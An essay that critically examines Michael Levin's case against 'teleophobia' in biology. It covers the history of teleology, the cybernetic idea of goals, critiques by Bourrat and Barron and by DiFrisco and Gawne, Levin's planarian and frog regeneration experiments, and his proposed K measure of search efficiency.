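# Michael Levin on "teleophobia" and the case for goals in science

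## What teleophobia is, and how Levin would test for goals

Teleophobia is the unwarranted refusal to attribute goals to systems that have them. Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett brought the word into current debate in 2020. They argued that biologists overlook real abilities of cells and tissues because they are trained to avoid talk of goals. Their argument belongs to a very old dispute about teleology, the practice of explaining something by the purpose it serves. Levin treats "this system has a goal" as a hypothesis that experimenters can test by finding out whether it helps them predict the system, control it and discover new things about it.

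In *Cognition all the way down*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Levin and Dennett (2020) observed that biologists describe mechanisms that copy DNA, attack antigens or capture prey, and then deny that such descriptions commit them to purposes of any kind. Levin and Dennett agreed that attributing purposes to everything is a mistake. But Newton's laws, which predict very well where a ball placed at the top of a hill will go, are useless for predicting where a mouse will go, so treating the mouse as a ball is also a mistake. They argued that this mistake is harmful because it hides the points at which a complex system is easiest to steer.

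### An old quarrel over purpose

The word is much older than the essay. Karl Ernst von Baer, a nineteenth-century embryologist, believed development heads towards goals. Gutfeldt (1989), in *The Evolution of Life on Earth*, reports that he mocked the fear of looking for such deeper causes as "teleophobia". The German form, *Teleophobie*, appears in 1876 in *Beiträge zur Descendenz-Theorie* by the zoologist Seidlitz, a Darwinian who was answering von Baer. Seidlitz thought von Baer had mainly meant to oppose this fear, and that Darwin's theory had already cured it.

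Their exchange anticipates much of the present one. Von Baer distinguished a *Zweck*, a purpose that someone consciously chooses, from a *Ziel*, an end that a process reaches by necessity, and he attributed only the second to nature. Seidlitz agreed that a hen's egg develops towards a goal in this second sense, since the parents' bodies fix the outcome in advance, but he denied that a future need can shape an organ now. Cow fetuses grow upper incisors that never break through the gum, and some moths that never feed as adults still form the beginnings of a proboscis. Since these organs have no future use, only their use by ancestors can explain them. Seidlitz also pointed out that von Baer, after excluding conscious purposes from nature, contradicted himself by tracing every goal to a governing reason behind it.

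Two later movements made the suspicion worse. Around 1900 the embryologist Hans Driesch explained the apparent goal-directedness of embryos by a non-mechanical agency he called entelechy, and the philosopher Henri Bergson presented evolution as driven by a vital impetus. Almost all professional biologists had abandoned such ideas by the 1950s, but the language of goals was still associated with them. Dresow and Love (2023) recount in *Teleonomy* that the biologist Colin Pittendrigh proposed the word "teleonomic" in 1958 so that biologists could call a system end-directed without implying that the end causes anything. Ernst Mayr adopted the word in 1961 and tied it to genetic programs. In his view, a bird that sets off on migration acts purposefully because it carries a program for doing so, whereas evolution carries no program and has no purpose.

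The new word, "teleonomy", did not last long. Monod, Williams and others used it for different things, and in the 1970s philosophers removed much of the need for it by pointing out that explanations by natural selection are already teleological in form. Hearts exist because they pump blood, in the sense that earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners leave descendants. This explanation does not require an effect to precede its cause. Dresow and Love now regard teleonomy as a product of the mid-century mood, for which they borrow the word "teleophobia".

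In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow offered another way to make purpose scientifically respectable. They explained purposeful behaviour as behaviour that a system corrects by using its own error. Their paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Such a system responds to a present signal, the gap between its current state and the state it is set to reach, so the future does not cause its behaviour. Levin's notion of a goal comes from this work.

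### From the thermostat to the argument

A household thermostat is a simple example of the loop. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the device compares the reading with a stored value, the setpoint. If the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on the furnace, keeps measuring as the room warms, and switches the furnace off when the temperature reaches the setpoint. In the cybernetic sense, a goal is the state that a system acts to reach or restore, and the system doesn't have to be aware of it. If someone opens a window in January, the furnace runs for longer. A person can also change the setpoint by turning the dial, without knowing how the thermostat is wired, and the same machinery will hold the room at the new temperature.

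Levin (2022), in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, built his general framework on this idea. He starts from the observation that every adult human was once a single cell, and that there is no moment in development or evolution when "just physics" stops and cognition begins. Bioengineers can also combine living tissue with machines in ways that fit no existing category. Levin concludes that cognitive abilities come in degrees, and that neither a system's material nor its origin settles how much of them it has, so one has to do experiments. Continuity supports the first conclusion less strongly than he sometimes suggests. An ability can increase gradually from zero, so the absence of a sharp line does not show that the simplest systems have a little of what humans have. The case for experiments does not depend on the first conclusion. If nobody can tell a system's abilities from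 what it is made of, a low estimate needs evidence as much as a high one does.

Biologists and psychologists have usually treated overestimating a mind as a worse mistake than underestimating one. Morgan's Canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out in the 1890s, forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty where a lower one will do. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, regard the canon as a deliberate bias towards low estimates, just as animism, which finds spirits in rivers and stones, is a bias towards high ones. Statisticians would call the animist's mistake a Type 1 error, seeing something that is not there, and the opposite mistake a Type 2 error, missing something that is. Levin objects that teleophobia guards against Type 1 errors but treats Type 2 errors as harmless. For example, if a tissue could respond to a simple instruction, but nobody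 tries giving it one because tissues are not supposed to take instructions, patients go without a treatment.

If scientists credit a system with an ability it lacks, the mistake can show up when someone tries to use that ability and nothing happens. Overlooking a real ability produces no failed experiment. This helps Levin's case because it explains how a field could underestimate its subject for decades without noticing. It also means that nobody can tell how much the field has missed until someone discovers part of it.

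Levin proposes ranking systems along what he calls an axis of persuadability, according to the kind of intervention that yields the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. A mechanical clock is at one end. Nobody can reward it or argue with it, so changing what it does means altering the hardware, which requires knowing the hardware well. A thermostat comes next, because someone who knows how to read and rewrite its setpoint can leave the rest to the device. An animal requires even less knowledge, because a trainer supplies rewards and punishments and the animal changes its own behaviour in response. A human being is at the far end, and may change the course of a life after hearing a good argument.

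Training a pigeon shows how much work this approach saves. A trainer who wants the bird to peck at a disc gives it grain whenever it does so, and the pigeon's brain makes the necessary changes to its own connections. Nobody could produce the same result by wiring the neurons one at a time. By contrast, the physics of heat flow predicts everything a thermos flask does, so saying that it "knows" which drinks to keep hot and which to keep cold adds nothing. Levin gives a similar warning that crediting a thermostat with hopes and dreams goes too far along the axis and brings no extra control. Someone who stays too close to the clock end has to try to manage every part by hand.

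Levin's approach is close to Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and desires. For example, a chess player facing a computer does best to assume that it wants to win. Dennett distinguished this from the physical stance, which predicts from physical facts, and the design stance, which predicts from what a thing is for. Levin acknowledges the similarity but shifts the emphasis from prediction to control, so that a claim about a system's goals becomes a claim about which tools will work on it.

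Observation alone cannot establish that a system has a goal. A river and a salmon on its outward journey both reach the sea, and from a distance they look equally determined. In *Nothing in biology makes sense without teleology*, a talk at Caltech, Levin said that the experimenter must put barriers between a system and its supposed goal and see how well it gets around them. This perturbation experiment can disprove the hypothesis. A system that stops at the first obstacle, or continues its usual movements and ends up somewhere else, did not have that goal.

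### The limits Levin sets

In their 2026 paper, Levin and David Resnik of the US National Institutes of Health define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. It need not be conscious or alive. They define a goal as an outcome that an agent promotes, whether or not the agent reaches it. On this definition, a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if it miscarries. They follow the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means. They then list 26 characteristics that may accompany intelligence, from persistence at the bottom, through learning and planning, to moral judgement.

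A system with goals must have at least persistence and plasticity. Persistence means it keeps working towards the goal despite difficulties. Plasticity means it can get there from different starting points and someone can change the goal. A thermostat has both, and Levin and Resnik accept it as an agent. They reject panpsychism, the view that all matter has some degree of mind, because things like a lump of granite or a diamond have neither persistence nor plasticity. They leave aside the question of why any physical system has experiences.

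The definitions are not fully consistent. A thermostat wired to a single furnace has one means of reaching its goal, so it meets the stated minimum but arguably fails James's test. Levin and Resnik also describe goal-directedness as a family-resemblance concept, which no set of necessary conditions can capture, yet they set two conditions that any intelligent system must meet. These inconsistencies do little damage to a programme meant to rank systems, but they do mean that it matters very little whether something just above the bottom of the scale, such as a thermostat, "really" counts as intelligent.

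Levin and Resnik accept that a physical mechanism underlies whatever a tissue does, and that anyone who looks closely enough will find chemistry, in a human brain as much as in an embryo. They deny only that the lowest level is always the best one to work at. A programmer does not fix software by solving equations for the electrons in the chip, although the electrons obey those equations. They concede that for some cases, including homeostasis, an account of causes and effects that doesn't mention agency may be better. This is a large concession, because their standard example of a minimal agent is a homeostatic device, but it follows from their rule that the most useful description is the one to use.

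Levin and Resnik's preferred test of a way of thinking's usefulness is fecundity, meaning whether it keeps leading to discoveries that its rivals did not suggest. They prefer this test because almost any theory can be made to fit a result afterwards. They admit that fecundity only shows over decades, so as a quicker sign they offer the ratio between what the experimenter puts in and what comes out. If a short, simple trigger makes cells build a whole organ, the experimenter has probably found the level at which the system is organised. But the ratio needs to be used with the barrier test, because a small input can also have a large effect where there is no goal, as when a match starts a forest fire.

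### Two questions that Bourrat and Barron keep apart

In the most careful reply to Levin so far, *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (BioScience, 2026), Bourrat and Barron agree that goals have a place in biology and that some biologists avoid them too anxiously. But they object to conflating whether a system is the kind of thing that could have a goal with whether it helps to explain the system as if it had one.

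For the first question, they propose a thought experiment in which the entity is moved to a random place in its normal environment, and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. A human gene fails because it would not generally get copied if it were loose in the nucleus, and the cell might well break it down in the cytoplasm. A chromosome carries the sites where copying starts, so it does a little better, but only inside the nucleus. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves from one place in the genome to another, encode the enzymes they need to do this, so they pass the test within a cell. Many single cells pass. Most tissues and organs fail, since a graft dies unless a surgeon connects it to a blood supply. Whole organisms mostly pass, and so do honey bee colonies, which beekeepers move by truck.

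If an entity can survive only in one particular position within something larger, Bourrat and Barron would assign any goal to the larger thing. A system that passes their test is only a candidate for having a goal. They decline to say whether any candidate really has one, because that would require settling what it takes to represent a goal. They defend only a "weak" teleology that is reducible in principle to physics and chemistry.

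The second question is whether an explanation is algorithmic or teleonomic. An algorithmic explanation goes through the mechanism step by step, while a teleonomic one, as Bourrat and Barron use the term, appeals to a goal or function. Together with the relocation test, this distinction gives four combinations, and they find legitimate examples of each.

| | Explained by mechanism alone | Explained by a goal |
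|---|---|---|
| **Fails the relocation test** | A standard biochemical pathway | A gene has the goal of making copies of itself |
| **Passes the relocation test** | How a bacterium regulates its genes | A cheetah hunts in order to obtain food |

The top right-hand box is the interesting one. A full mechanical account of the heart would fill a book, and "the heart is for pumping blood" is often enough, although a heart cannot maintain itself outside a body. Evolutionary biologists have usefully described genes as striving to multiply, knowing that genes don't strive for anything. Such shorthand also helps researchers think of experiments, but it can mislead them. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, and this obscured how much the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron therefore warn against teleophilia, the indiscriminate attribution of goals,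 which they consider at least as harmful as teleophobia. Schaetzle and Hendlin had already suggested the word in *Between Teleophilia and Teleophobia* (2021), as a counterpart to Levin and Dennett's "teleophobia".

Bourrat and Barron call their relocation test crude. The result depends on which surroundings count as normal, a choice they admit is partly arbitrary. A more serious problem for a dispute with Levin is that the test measures self-sufficiency, and a system can correct its errors without being self-sufficient. A thermostat would fail, though Bourrat and Barron apply the test only to living things. Tissues, the systems on which Levin has built his case, mostly fail too. This shows that a tissue depends on its body, but not whether the tissue, while the body keeps it alive, works towards a particular shape and finds another route when an experimenter blocks the first.

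### "Useful to say" and "really so"

Bourrat and Barron find it hard to tell which of the two questions Levin is answering, and they call his work a prime example of goal language whose intended meaning is unclear. They find that the Aeon essay officially stays within science but often sounds as though goals were genuine features of cells. They are surprised to see Dennett's name on it, given how firmly he tied talk of goals to its usefulness for prediction. They blame much of the field's confusion on people who move from one box of the table to another without noticing.

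Levin's texts support both readings, that attributing goals is useful and that the goals are real. Levin and Resnik describe the detection of agency as "observer-dependent (not objective)", and in the Caltech talk Levin called statements about goals "observer-relative interaction protocol claims", meaning that the speaker announces which tools he intends to try. But Levin and Dennett rejected the idea that humans have real goals and everything else has only "as if" ones. Levin wrote in Noema's *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)* in 2025 that he takes the existence of goals in cells and tissues seriously enough to have staked his laboratory career on it. Levin and Resnik combine both readings in their reply to an objection, where they start from the practical benefits of treating a system as intelligent and end by demanding that scientists regard such systems as "bona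 fide subjects" of behavioural science.

Dependence on an observer does not by itself make Levin inconsistent. Whether a page of Greek is legible depends on the reader, yet it is a fact that one reader can read it and another cannot. Detecting something may also take skill, even if its existence does not depend on that skill. But Levin and Resnik's claim goes beyond detection. They write that a goal exists whenever the tools of control theory or behavioural science give good traction on a system. This definition equates a goal's reality with the usefulness of those tools, so Levin is not making an unjustified leap from one to the other.

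Evolutionary biologists have found it very useful for half a century to think of genes as striving to multiply, so by Levin's definition genes have goals, which few people who use the idea believe. The discoveries that come from goal talk don't justify the definition either. If goal talk leads to discoveries even about things that have no goals, as Bourrat and Barron plausibly maintain, then a discovery made with its help doesn't show that a goal was there. The complaint succeeds against this part of Levin's position.

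Levin has a better argument, which does not depend on the observer in the same way. A system that corrects its errors must store its target somewhere, and in the Caltech talk he concluded that an experimenter should be able to find it. A thermostat's setting exists whether or not anyone looks at it, and changing it changes the temperature at which the room settles without altering the furnace. In living tissue, the equivalent would be a physical state that an experimenter could alter briefly without changing the genes. The tissue would then build towards the new target and return to it when disturbed.

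## Experiments on living tissue

Levin's laboratory has looked for a stored target of this kind mainly in planarians, freshwater flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a small piece. When a planarian's head and tail are cut off, the trunk grows a new head at the front and a new tail at the back, and then stops. Cells at both wounds have the same genes, so some other difference must determine which end grows the head.

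Levin thinks that part of this difference is electrical. Every cell maintains a small voltage across its outer membrane, and channels called gap junctions let charged atoms flow between neighbouring cells. He calls the arrangement of these voltages across a tissue a bioelectric pattern. In a normal planarian, cells near the head are depolarised compared with cells in the tail, meaning that their voltage is smaller. Levin proposes that this pattern stores the shape that the worm rebuilds.

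### Worms that grow two heads

*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017) tested this on the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*. The researchers cut off the worms' heads and tails and soaked the trunks for three days in a weak solution of octanol, an alcohol that blocks gap junctions. Then they moved the trunks to spring water and examined them three weeks after the cut. A quarter had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and about 3% had irregular shapes and no eyes. All the worms came from one clonal line. Octanol does not cause mutations, and it leaves the tissue within about a day. Silencing the genes for three gap-junction proteins also produces two-headed worms, so the second head is unlikely to be an unrelated side effect of octanol.

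Durant and colleagues then cut the survivors again under various conditions.

| Worms cut | Treatment after the cut | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated worms | Octanol | 593 | 25% two-headed |
| Two-headed worms | Water | 100 | 100% two-headed |
| Normal-looking worms from the octanol group | Water | 155 | 23% two-headed |
| Normal-looking worms from the octanol group | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% two-headed |
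| Normal-looking worms from the octanol group | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% two-headed |
| Two-headed worms | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% one-headed |
| Two-headed worms | Carrier liquid only | 102 | 100% two-headed |

The team at first assumed that octanol had not worked on the worms that looked normal. But when they cut these worms again in plain water, up to eight weeks after the original operation, almost a quarter grew two heads. According to Durant and colleagues, untreated trunks of this size never do.

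The team looked for a hidden difference between these worms and untreated ones. They found no head tissue in the tail. A gene that marks the early head was active only at the front, a gene that marks the tail was as active as usual, and the dividing stem cells were in their usual places. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that worms that went on to grow a second head had a depolarised region near the tail, resembling the one normal worms have near the head.

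This suggested a way to reverse the effect. SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and increases the voltage across planarian cells, returned about a third of the two-headed worms to a single head, and they remained single-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting. The drug can also suppress head growth in ordinary worms, so the loss of a head in the first round is not surprising. It is harder to explain why the worms stayed single-headed in later rounds if the drug's effect was only temporary.

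Levin concludes that the experimenters rewrote a stored target. In an announcement by the Allen Institute (2017), he said that researchers can edit the shape a worm will regenerate so that it differs from the worm's current anatomy. He compares the bioelectric pattern to software running on genetic hardware. The experimenter makes one brief change, like resetting a thermostat, and the worm's cells build the new shape.

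### How much the worms support

The flatworm results are relevant to two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a body reaches the same end state despite disturbance, and the second is that an experimenter can change the end state it reaches.

Ordinary regeneration supports the claim about disturbance, and so does an experiment on another flatworm. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015), in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, beheaded *Girardia dorotocephala* and treated it with octanol. Some worms grew heads and brains shaped like those of other planarian species. Popular Science's *Scientists Have Made Worms With Heads Resembling Other Species* reported that the heads and brains returned to the normal shape after a couple of weeks, however large the initial change had been. Octanol had disturbed how the heads were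 built but not the shape they finally reached. A planarian trunk can also live and rebuild itself in a dish of water, unlike most tissues, which Bourrat and Barron consider poor candidates for having goals because they cannot survive alone.

The evidence for rewriting is good but less tidy than the comparison with a dial suggests. Turning a thermostat reliably changes its setting, but octanol changed the outcome in only about a quarter of worms, and the rest grew back with the usual form. Durant and colleagues' computer model also describes something closer to a broken dial. They suppose that in a healthy worm a signal passes from front to back through the gap junctions and keeps the normal outcome dominant. Octanol interrupts the signal, so a head or a tail may form at the rear wound by chance. A tail that forms under these conditions is depolarised and continues to block the signal, which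 leaves the next outcome to chance as well.

On this account, the normal-looking worms have lost their old target without acquiring a definite new one. The two-headed worms do have a definite outcome, since all 100 grew two heads again. But a trunk cut from between the two heads may grow a head at each wound because of the tissue left there. So neither group has a fixed new target that differs from its existing anatomy.

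Brief treatment with SCH-28080 fills part of this gap. It reduced the share of normal-looking worms that grew two heads from 23% to 1%, and the single-headed worms it produced went on producing only single-headed worms. This is the study's best evidence that a change in voltage can set what a worm will build later.

This result does not prove that the voltage pattern itself stores the memory. The dye shows only the outermost few layers of cells. Durant and colleagues mostly measured worms that later grew two heads, so they did not establish that a depolarised tail distinguishes those worms from treated worms that grew one head. They also checked only a few genes, and they expect other lasting changes in the cells to contribute. Voltage might maintain the memory, or changing the voltage might be a convenient way to change a memory that the cells hold in some other form.

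### Rival mechanisms and repeat experiments

The standard molecular account of head and tail formation centres on Wnt signalling, a chemical pathway that many animals use to lay out their bodies. High Wnt activity produces a tail and low activity a head. The review *An insight into planarian regeneration* explains that silencing β-catenin-1, a gene in this pathway, makes planarians grow heads at any wound. *Evolutionary dynamics of whole-body regeneration across planarian flatworms* compares species with differing abilities to regrow heads and reports that inhibiting Wnt rescued all the head-regeneration defects studied. Researchers can therefore produce extra heads and restore missing ones without referring to goals or voltages.

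Durant and colleagues reply that the Wnt models available in 2017 could not explain why two-headedness lasts through repeated cuts, why the outcome is partly random, or why changing voltage reverses it. They also showed that an electrical disturbance can override a tail that has begun to form. They left trunks in water for two days, by which time a tail gene was active at the rear wound, and then added octanol for three days. In three of ten worms the gene's activity was no longer visible, and in three more it was weaker. Wilke's *Image of the Day*, in The Scientist, describes a later study in which the Tufts team identified electrical signals as the first step in rebuilding, before genes that become active about six hours after a cut. Voltage may thus act on the same chemical pathways that the standard account describes, in which case the two accounts concern different stages of one mechanism.

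*Neural control of body-plan axis in regenerating planaria* (Pietak, Bischof and colleagues, 2019), from Levin's own laboratory, offers a more awkward rival explanation. It presents a computer model that explains how a wide range of molecular and physiological treatments affect head and tail regeneration. Transport along the worm's nerves is central to the model. The team tested it by making L-shaped cuts that pushed nerves out of their usual alignment, and concluded that the nervous system directs the head-to-tail layout. The model includes no anatomical goal, yet it made new predictions that guided new experiments.

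Pietak and colleagues also made two-headed worms with the same octanol treatment, so Levin's laboratory can produce them repeatedly. No outside group appears to have published a full repeat of the experiment, including the second cutting of normal-looking worms. The closest independent work is *Bioelectrical control of axial regeneration in planaria flatworms* (2019), in which Rajnicek, Ihalainen and colleagues at Aberdeen applied an electric field to trunks for one hour. When the field opposed the worm's internal one, the surviving trunks did not all have eyes until day eight, compared with day six in the controls, and some eyes appeared in the wrong place. This supports a role for electricity in regeneration, but 40% of those trunks died, compared with 7% of the controls, so damage may explain some of the delay. Rajnicek and colleagues reported no two-headed worms and did not test for a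 lasting change.

Outside critics have also questioned how unusual two-headed planarians are. After Levin's group sent 15 trunks into space and one came back with two heads, Sluys and Stocchino (2017), in *Bipolarity in planarians is not induced by space travel*, pointed out that such worms also appear in other experiments and even spontaneously in stock cultures. The group's reply, *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration*, drew on records of many thousands of *D. japonica* over 17 years and objected that most of the critics' cases came from other species. A low background rate could plausibly explain one worm in 15, but not a quarter of the almost 600 worms in the octanol experiment. The criticism still matters for that experiment, because it suggests that planarians become two-headed fairly easily. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*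 lists several other drugs that have this effect, including some that act on serotonin and dopamine. Octanol may push a worm into one of a few available forms, which is more limited control than specifying any shape the experimenter wants.

### Heads that tolerate barium

Levin uses another planarian experiment to argue that living tissue can solve problems it has not met before. Barium chloride blocks the channels through which potassium leaves cells, and it makes a planarian's head degenerate. In 2019 Emmons-Bell and colleagues, also in Levin's laboratory, reported that worms left in the solution grew new heads that tolerated it. The activity of relatively few genes had changed, and Levin asks how the cells found that small set among the enormous number of possible changes. The case interests him because the worm still ends up with a working head but gets there by new means. He has since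 used these worms to calculate a score for how efficiently living systems search.

The original comparison used tissue pooled from many worms, which hid differences between individuals, and did not separate genes that respond to barium from genes that respond to growing any new head. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026), in *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, addressed both problems. They placed 50 worms individually in barium and 35 in water. Most of the barium worms lost and regrew their heads, though some died. After 23 days the team measured gene activity in 12 worms with new barium-tolerant heads, six undisturbed worms, and six that had grown from tail pieces in plain water.

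In the barium worms, 132 of almost 40,000 genes differed in activity from those of the undisturbed worms. In the worms that had grown from tail pieces, 1,853 did. Only 42 genes were on both lists, so the changes in the barium worms were not just the usual aftermath of regeneration. Several of the genes that became more active help to move charged atoms across membranes, as expected if the cells were compensating for blocked channels.

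Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest that worms in barium may have built heads without switching on genes that regeneration normally uses but doesn't strictly need. That would fit William James's definition of intelligence. They acknowledge that the usual genes may instead have been active earlier and become less active by the time of sampling. The comparison is also uneven, because a tail piece has to rebuild much more than a head.

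Showing that the worms searched for a solution is harder. Ten of the 12 had very similar gene activity, and the other two resembled each other. Kapsetaki and colleagues consider this inconsistent with each worm finding its own solution among a large number of possibilities. Worms kept alone and worms kept in groups of 30 differed consistently in only two gene transcripts. This agreement would be expected if planarians have an inherited response to disturbed salt balance that also happens to work against barium. Worms that searched efficiently might also reach the same solution, so the agreement does not rule out Levin's reading. The team sequenced only worms that had fully regrown their heads, and only at one point in time, so the data omit any failed attempts by worms that died or by the survivors before they recovered.

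### A leg after a one-day treatment

Levin and Resnik use a frog experiment to argue that intervening at the right level takes little effort. Adult frogs normally replace a lost leg with little more than a spike of cartilage. In 2022 Murugan and colleagues enclosed the stumps of adult clawed frogs for 24 hours in a silicone cap containing a gel with five drugs. Over the next 18 months the frogs grew leg-like limbs that contained bone and nerves, responded to touch and helped them swim. But the limbs were incomplete, and their toes had no bones.

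The treatment lasted one day and the growth lasted a year and a half, which Levin and Resnik take to show that the cells carried out most of the process without further treatment. This reliance on the cells is the practical appeal of Levin's scale of persuadability, and the experiment shows that the scale can be useful in medicine.

The case for a goal is weaker here than in the flatworms. Murugan's team did not remove part of a growing limb to see whether it reached the same form by another route, and they did not identify and alter a stored target. Without such tests, the one-day treatment may simply have set off a process that has no goal, as a match starts a forest fire. The treatment also relied heavily on ordinary knowledge of mechanisms, since the team chose drugs to limit inflammation and scarring and to encourage the growth of nerves, blood vessels and muscle. Any estimate of how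 little effort the control took should include the effort of finding the trigger.

### Whether thinking about goals led to the discoveries

Levin claims more broadly that researchers who think about goals discover things that those who think only about mechanisms would miss. DiFrisco and Gawne (2024), in *Biological agency*, reject this kind of claim, though their main target is work in evolutionary biology. They find no empirical evidence that treating organisms as agents can advance experimental research, and argue that feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. They also require a goal to be linked to something detectable besides the behaviour it is meant to explain. Otherwise the explanation is circular: the worm's goal of growing a head is supposed to explain why it grew one, but the new head is the only evidence of the goal.

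In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball accuses critics of biological agency of a category error. He argues that agency, like photosynthesis, is a phenomenon that needs a mechanical explanation, not a rival to such explanations. Natural selection made foxes chase hares, but knowing this isn't enough to predict when a particular fox will give up. That prediction also requires knowing how hungry the fox is, what else it has to do and how its brain weighs these things. Ball agrees that some advocates of agency have overreached, and he considers the demand for a detectable goal a good point. He answers that circuits in the fox's brain govern the chase, and that researchers can in principle detect them.

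The flatworm experiments are a better reply to the charge of circularity than the fox example, because Durant and colleagues measured a voltage difference before they cut the worms, and changing the voltage changed what grew. The experiments are also hard to reconcile with DiFrisco and Gawne's suggestion, which Ball quotes, that an organism's goals are outcomes that improve its evolutionary fitness. Nothing suggests that natural selection favoured two-headed planarians, yet a two-headed worm rebuilds both heads each time it is cut. Selection may explain why planarians have machinery that can hold a body pattern, but it doesn't explain the two-headed pattern.

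That machinery could still be what DiFrisco and Gawne mean by a feedback mechanism, and in the cybernetic sense a feedback mechanism with a stored target has a goal. So the two sides may disagree about little more than vocabulary when it comes to the worms. Their main disagreement is about whether the vocabulary leads to new experiments. Ball does not settle this, because he offers good questions that a theory of agency might address, such as how an organism resolves conflicts between its goals, rather than discoveries that such a theory has already produced.

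Levin and Resnik argue that molecular biology can explain their results afterwards, but that knowing the properties of the genes and proteins was not enough to make the discoveries. They credit their results to applying the tools of behavioural science to tissues. They are right to distinguish explaining a result from finding it, and critics who show only that a mechanism exists have not answered their argument.

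The history of the flatworm work gives their claim mixed support, because an idea about mechanism was enough to direct researchers' attention to voltage. Durant and colleagues quote T. H. Morgan, who studied planarian regeneration long before he became famous for his work on heredity. Morgan suggested that differences in electrical potential might explain why one end grows a head, and that worms with abnormal heads would be a good test. In the 1940s and 1950s, Marsh and Beams used external electric fields to change the head-to-tail direction of planarian fragments.

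The second cutting of the normal-looking worms is a better example for Levin. Durant and colleagues report that other laboratories had counted such worms as unaffected by treatment. A researcher who believes that a body stores its target anatomy separately from its present anatomy has an obvious reason to cut them again. A researcher who suspected that octanol had left a lasting chemical change would also have had a reason, but apparently nobody acted on it. The idea of a stored target was therefore useful to this team, but this doesn't show that the discovery depended on it, because no comparable laboratory spent the same years studying the same worms without talking about goals.

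A fairer test would be to ask both kinds of researcher for predictions before an experiment. Octanol would have been a good case because it changed the number of heads permanently in one species, but changed head shape for only a few weeks in another. Levin's team was not sure how to explain this difference when they found it, although they already had the idea of a stored target.

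## Computer models and a numerical measure

Levin and his collaborators have looked for unplanned abilities in very short computer programs. The programmer wrote every rule, so a sceptic can't attribute a surprising ability to an undiscovered mechanism, as is always possible with living tissue. The researchers have also proposed a numerical measure for comparing the abilities of cells, worms and software.

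### The saving over blind search

In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, an article for the philosophy journal Synthese, Chis-Ciure and Levin treat intelligence as efficient search. They start from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who in the 1970s described human problem-solving as a search through a space of possible situations. Chis-Ciure and Levin's version of this space has five parts. For a mouse in a maze, the states are the positions it can occupy, the moves are its steps, each of which takes energy, and the constraints are the walls. The evaluation ranks positions, for instance by their distance from the cheese, and the horizon is how many steps ahead the mouse can consider.

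Their measure, K, compares the mouse with a blind searcher that chooses at random among the moves the walls allow:

K = log₁₀ (average cost of blind search ÷ average cost of the system's own search)

If blind search takes 10,000 steps on average and the mouse takes 50, the mouse is 200 times more efficient and K is about 2.3. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each additional unit of K means a tenfold reduction in steps.

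Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K for two organisms. The first is *Dictyostelium discoideum*, an amoeba that crawls towards the source of a chemical called cyclic AMP. They consider a journey of 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths. Measurements of undirected crawling suggest that an amoeba moving at random would take between 15,000 and 20,000 seconds to cover this distance. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that an amoeba following the chemical takes about 100 seconds. This is 150 to 200 times faster, so K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

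The second example is the planarian that loses its head in barium and grows a new one that tolerates it. About 2,700 of its gene transcripts differ in activity afterwards. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires a particular set of ten of these to change together, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible sets. If each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tried one new set every 30 hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 37 days, or 3.2 million seconds, so it is about 10²¹ times faster than blind search, and K is about 21.

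### How much the baseline decides

Chis-Ciure and Levin warn that K "is only as good as the null model", meaning the blind search that serves as the baseline. This matters little for the amoeba, since another standard formula for random wandering halves the blind search time but lowers K only to between 1.88 and 2.00. The time for the directed journey looks less certain. They also report that the amoeba extends itself by about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. If each extension carried the cell forward by its full length, the journey would take 500 seconds and K would be about 1.5, which is still well above chance.

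The flatworm figure is much more sensitive to its assumptions. Nobody knows how many genes have to change for a worm to tolerate barium, and the assumed number, ten, largely determines the result. The result also depends on how many genes there are to choose from, and Kapsetaki and colleagues later counted only 132. The table shows the results for other values, with the rest of Chis-Ciure and Levin's calculation unchanged.

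| Genes to choose from | Genes that must change together | K |
|---|---|---|
| 2,700 | 10 | 21 |
| 2,700 | 5 | 8.6 |
| 2,700 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 132 | 10 | 8.0 |

Chis-Ciure and Levin call their estimate conservative because they counted only the genes that responded, rather than all 138,026 known coding sequences. But this method gives a lower score to a worm that changes fewer genes, even though Levin was impressed by how few genes these worms changed.

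The baseline also assumes that nine correct changes are worth no more than none. If each correct change helped a little and cells kept whatever helped, the stem cells could test all 2,700 genes one at a time within a single 30-hour cycle, and ten such cycles would take less than two weeks. This trial and error would score slightly higher than the worm did, as would an inherited response that needed no search. A high K rules out blind search, which few biologists would have expected in a flatworm, but it doesn't show what the system does instead.

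### A ball in a bowl

K can be high even for things that merely settle, so it does not seem to measure the pursuit of goals. A ball on a curved track, starting 100 steps from the lowest point with a wall behind it, rolls down in 100 steps. A ball that moved left or right at random would need 10,000 steps on average. The rolling ball therefore has a K of 2, close to the amoeba's score. On a track ten times as long, its K would be 3.

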